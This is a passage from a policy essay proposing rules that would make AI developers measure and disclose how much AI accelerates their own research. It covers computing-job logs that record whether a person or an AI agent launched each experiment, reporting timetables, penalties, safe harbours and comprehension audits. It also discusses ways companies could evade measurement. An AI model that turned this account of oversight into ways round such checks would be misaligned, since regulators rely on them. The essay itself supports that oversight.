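Outside evaluators can only partly solve the problem of missing data. They can reanalyse computing logs and test models, but they can't recover answers to a staff survey that nobody ran last year. They would need the power to order trials and surveys, and to write the survey questions. Staff could still give the answers they thought would help their employer.

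A fixed timetable would prevent companies from delaying measurement indefinitely. Dean and Larsen suggest disclosing computing use every two weeks, which seems feasible for figures that software can compile automatically. METR's assessment of Anthropic took eleven weeks, so every six months would be more realistic for a full estimate. The timetable would also require standard tests whenever staff began using a new model internally. The regulator could agree the dates and method with each company in advance, as the EPA sometimes does for environmental audits. Companies might still time internal releases so that a large gain fell just after a reporting date, but the tests on each new model would soon reveal it.

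### Keeping the raw data

Dean and Larsen would have companies log every computing job, including who or what started it, the type and number of chips, the time, and the code and data it used. If an AI agent started the job, the log would identify the agent. An auditor could then tell whether a person or an AI had launched each experiment, even if the company had never tried to find out.

If developers must keep these records, leaving them unanalysed is pointless, because someone else can analyse them later. The same duty should cover old models, test results and survey responses. It could also cover proposals for speedup studies and the reasons any were rejected, which would be the best evidence of strategic ignorance.

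But a duty to keep proposals could discourage people from writing them down. Meta's lawyers told researchers to copy them on sensitive emails and limit who saw the findings, and an AI developer's lawyers could suggest discussing new studies only in person. Computing logs don't have this weakness, since a company needs a scheduling system to run a large training job.

### Confidential or public results

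Companies object less to giving sensitive figures to a regulator than to publishing them. Confidential reporting removes one excuse for withholding evidence, and a company loses less by measuring. But the public cannot check whether the regulator has understood the evidence or responded to it.

Chan and colleagues suggest that governments could collect some of the data confidentially, perhaps as industry-wide totals. Totals would protect confidentiality less than usual because there are so few leading developers. If three companies reported, each could subtract its own figure and learn the sum of the other two. A better compromise might be to publish each company's overall estimate, with its range and method, and keep the details of experiments and training confidential.

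Dean and Larsen would have companies publish their computing figures where false statements carry penalties, such as in financial disclosures. They expect this to make chief executives and boards check the numbers carefully. They also warn that the penalties would not cover every case, because a company can shift its work into favourable categories without explicitly lying.

### What happens when there is no estimate

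The protocol would have to specify a penalty for not measuring, because without one a company could ignore the requirement. A fine might have to reach hundreds of millions of dollars to deter the largest developers. An alternative is to presume that any company that doesn't measure has a very large speedup, so that it automatically faces the same consequences as if it had reported one.

A company could still make only a minimal effort at its estimate. It might survey twelve people, report that its acceleration is somewhere between 0.8 and 4, and say truthfully that this is the best it can do with the data. The regulator could respond by using the top of the range, which would give the company a reason to narrow it. But careful work also produces wide ranges. METR's main interval for Anthropic runs from 1.5 to 2.8, so this rule would treat Anthropic's acceleration as 2.8 even after the most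 thorough assessment anyone has published.

A fairer version would use the top of the range only to decide which companies must do further testing. A company whose range extended above the threshold would have to run additional tests chosen by the regulator. If it ran them competently and the answer was still uncertain, the regulator would use the central estimate. Companies that truly can't measure their speedup would then lose some time and money but avoid the full presumption. The regulator would have to judge competence case by case, and companies would dispute its judgments.

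A safe harbour can reduce what a developer loses from a bad result. For example, the law could bar the use of a speedup estimate as evidence in a lawsuit, as long as the developer had followed the protocol. In the earlier example, a developer that faced no penalty for silence measured only if it thought the chance of a crossing was below 25 per cent. If lawsuits accounted for 60 of the 100 it stood to lose and a safe harbour removed them, it would measure if it thought the chance was below 62.5 per cent.

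The developers most certain of crossing the threshold would still refuse to measure, because the safe harbour doesn't protect them from delays or restrictions. Extending it to cover delays and restrictions would defeat much of the purpose of measuring. The safe harbour also shouldn't protect a company that discarded unfavourable results or misled the evaluators.

### Auditing understanding instead of speed

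A regulator can't tell what to do from a speedup figure alone. Bodkin and colleagues make this objection to the metrics of Chan and colleagues, which don't specify a value at which the risk becomes excessive. Bodkin and colleagues propose comprehension audits, in which independent auditors choose a piece of research and question the people responsible for it, who may not consult AI when they answer.

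At least one of those people must thoroughly understand each part of the contribution's design, how the code behaves and how the team did the work. The standard is lower for the findings, and nobody has to explain why a model behaves as it does if the field doesn't know. A team that fails must stop work on that contribution, and on any release that depends on it, until the team passes. Repeated failures would suspend the unit's authority to release anything.

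A company can't avoid these audits by declining to collect data, because the audit itself produces the evidence. The auditors choose which projects to examine, so the company can't put forward only those its staff understand best. It could still have staff memorise AI-prepared explanations, but follow-up questions should reveal if their understanding is shallow.

Comprehension audits address one of the two dangers that Toner and colleagues describe, the loss of human understanding that automation can bring. They don't address the other, that governments have less time to prepare, because a team could understand every experiment and still be making progress at three times the old rate. The audits would therefore be useful alongside a speedup measurement, but a poor substitute for it.

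### The case against a mandate

The best argument against compulsory measurement is that the science isn't ready. METR had to rethink its trial within months of starting it, and the published estimates of AI's share of Anthropic's acceleration range from under half to 80 per cent. Bodkin and colleagues also cite a survey by Field, Douglas and Krueger in which 14 of 25 AI researchers ranked automated AI research as a serious or primary risk. Yet participants doubted that anyone could define effective red lines for it. One thought that the more concrete a red line was, the less it had to do with the risk of an intelligence explosion.

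This is a strong argument against imposing severe restrictions based on one number, but a much weaker one against requiring companies to keep records, preserve old models and run standard tests. Researchers need those data to improve the science, and companies cannot recover old models and logs after deleting them.

A simpler law might require companies only to disclose how they use AI. *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, has proposed compulsory disclosure of AI's role in developing new models. Disclosure costs less than measurement and requires less agreement about methods. But unless the law also requires some measurement, a developer can describe its coding agents in detail without knowing how much they speed up its research.

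Cost is a weaker objection for the largest companies. METR's work at Anthropic took about 27 person-weeks, not counting Anthropic's own staff. Even several such assessments a year would be a trivial expense for a company that spends billions of dollars on computing. Large randomised trials would be more burdensome because they slow down the company's own researchers, so a protocol should probably require them only occasionally and on a small sample of tasks. A rule that covered small developers would be harder to justify.

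Secrecy is a more serious concern. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes Pachocki acknowledging that publishing OpenAI's loss figures gave competitors a clearer picture of where the company stood. Pachocki decided that the urgency of shared safety measures outweighed this. Other companies may be more cautious, as Anthropic was when it redacted most of METR's key evidence. Confidential reporting would avoid publication, but a regulator that held research data from every leading developer would be an attractive target for spies. Evaluators could reduce this risk by working inside the companies and taking away only their conclusions, though the regulator would then find it harder to check their work.

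The last objection is that lawmakers might write a bad metric into law. If Congress had chosen a coding benchmark in 2024, developers might now be filing meaningless perfect scores. Similarly, New York requires employers to use a formula for measuring bias in hiring software that can miss bias among the top candidates. Lawmakers can reduce this risk if the statute sets only the quantity to be measured, the deadlines and the duty to keep records, and an agency updates the tests.

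If the tests were updated often, companies could lobby to replace any that began to show a large speedup. The agency could require developers to run both the old test and the new one for a year. If the two gave very different estimates of the speedup, outsiders could ask why before the old test was dropped.
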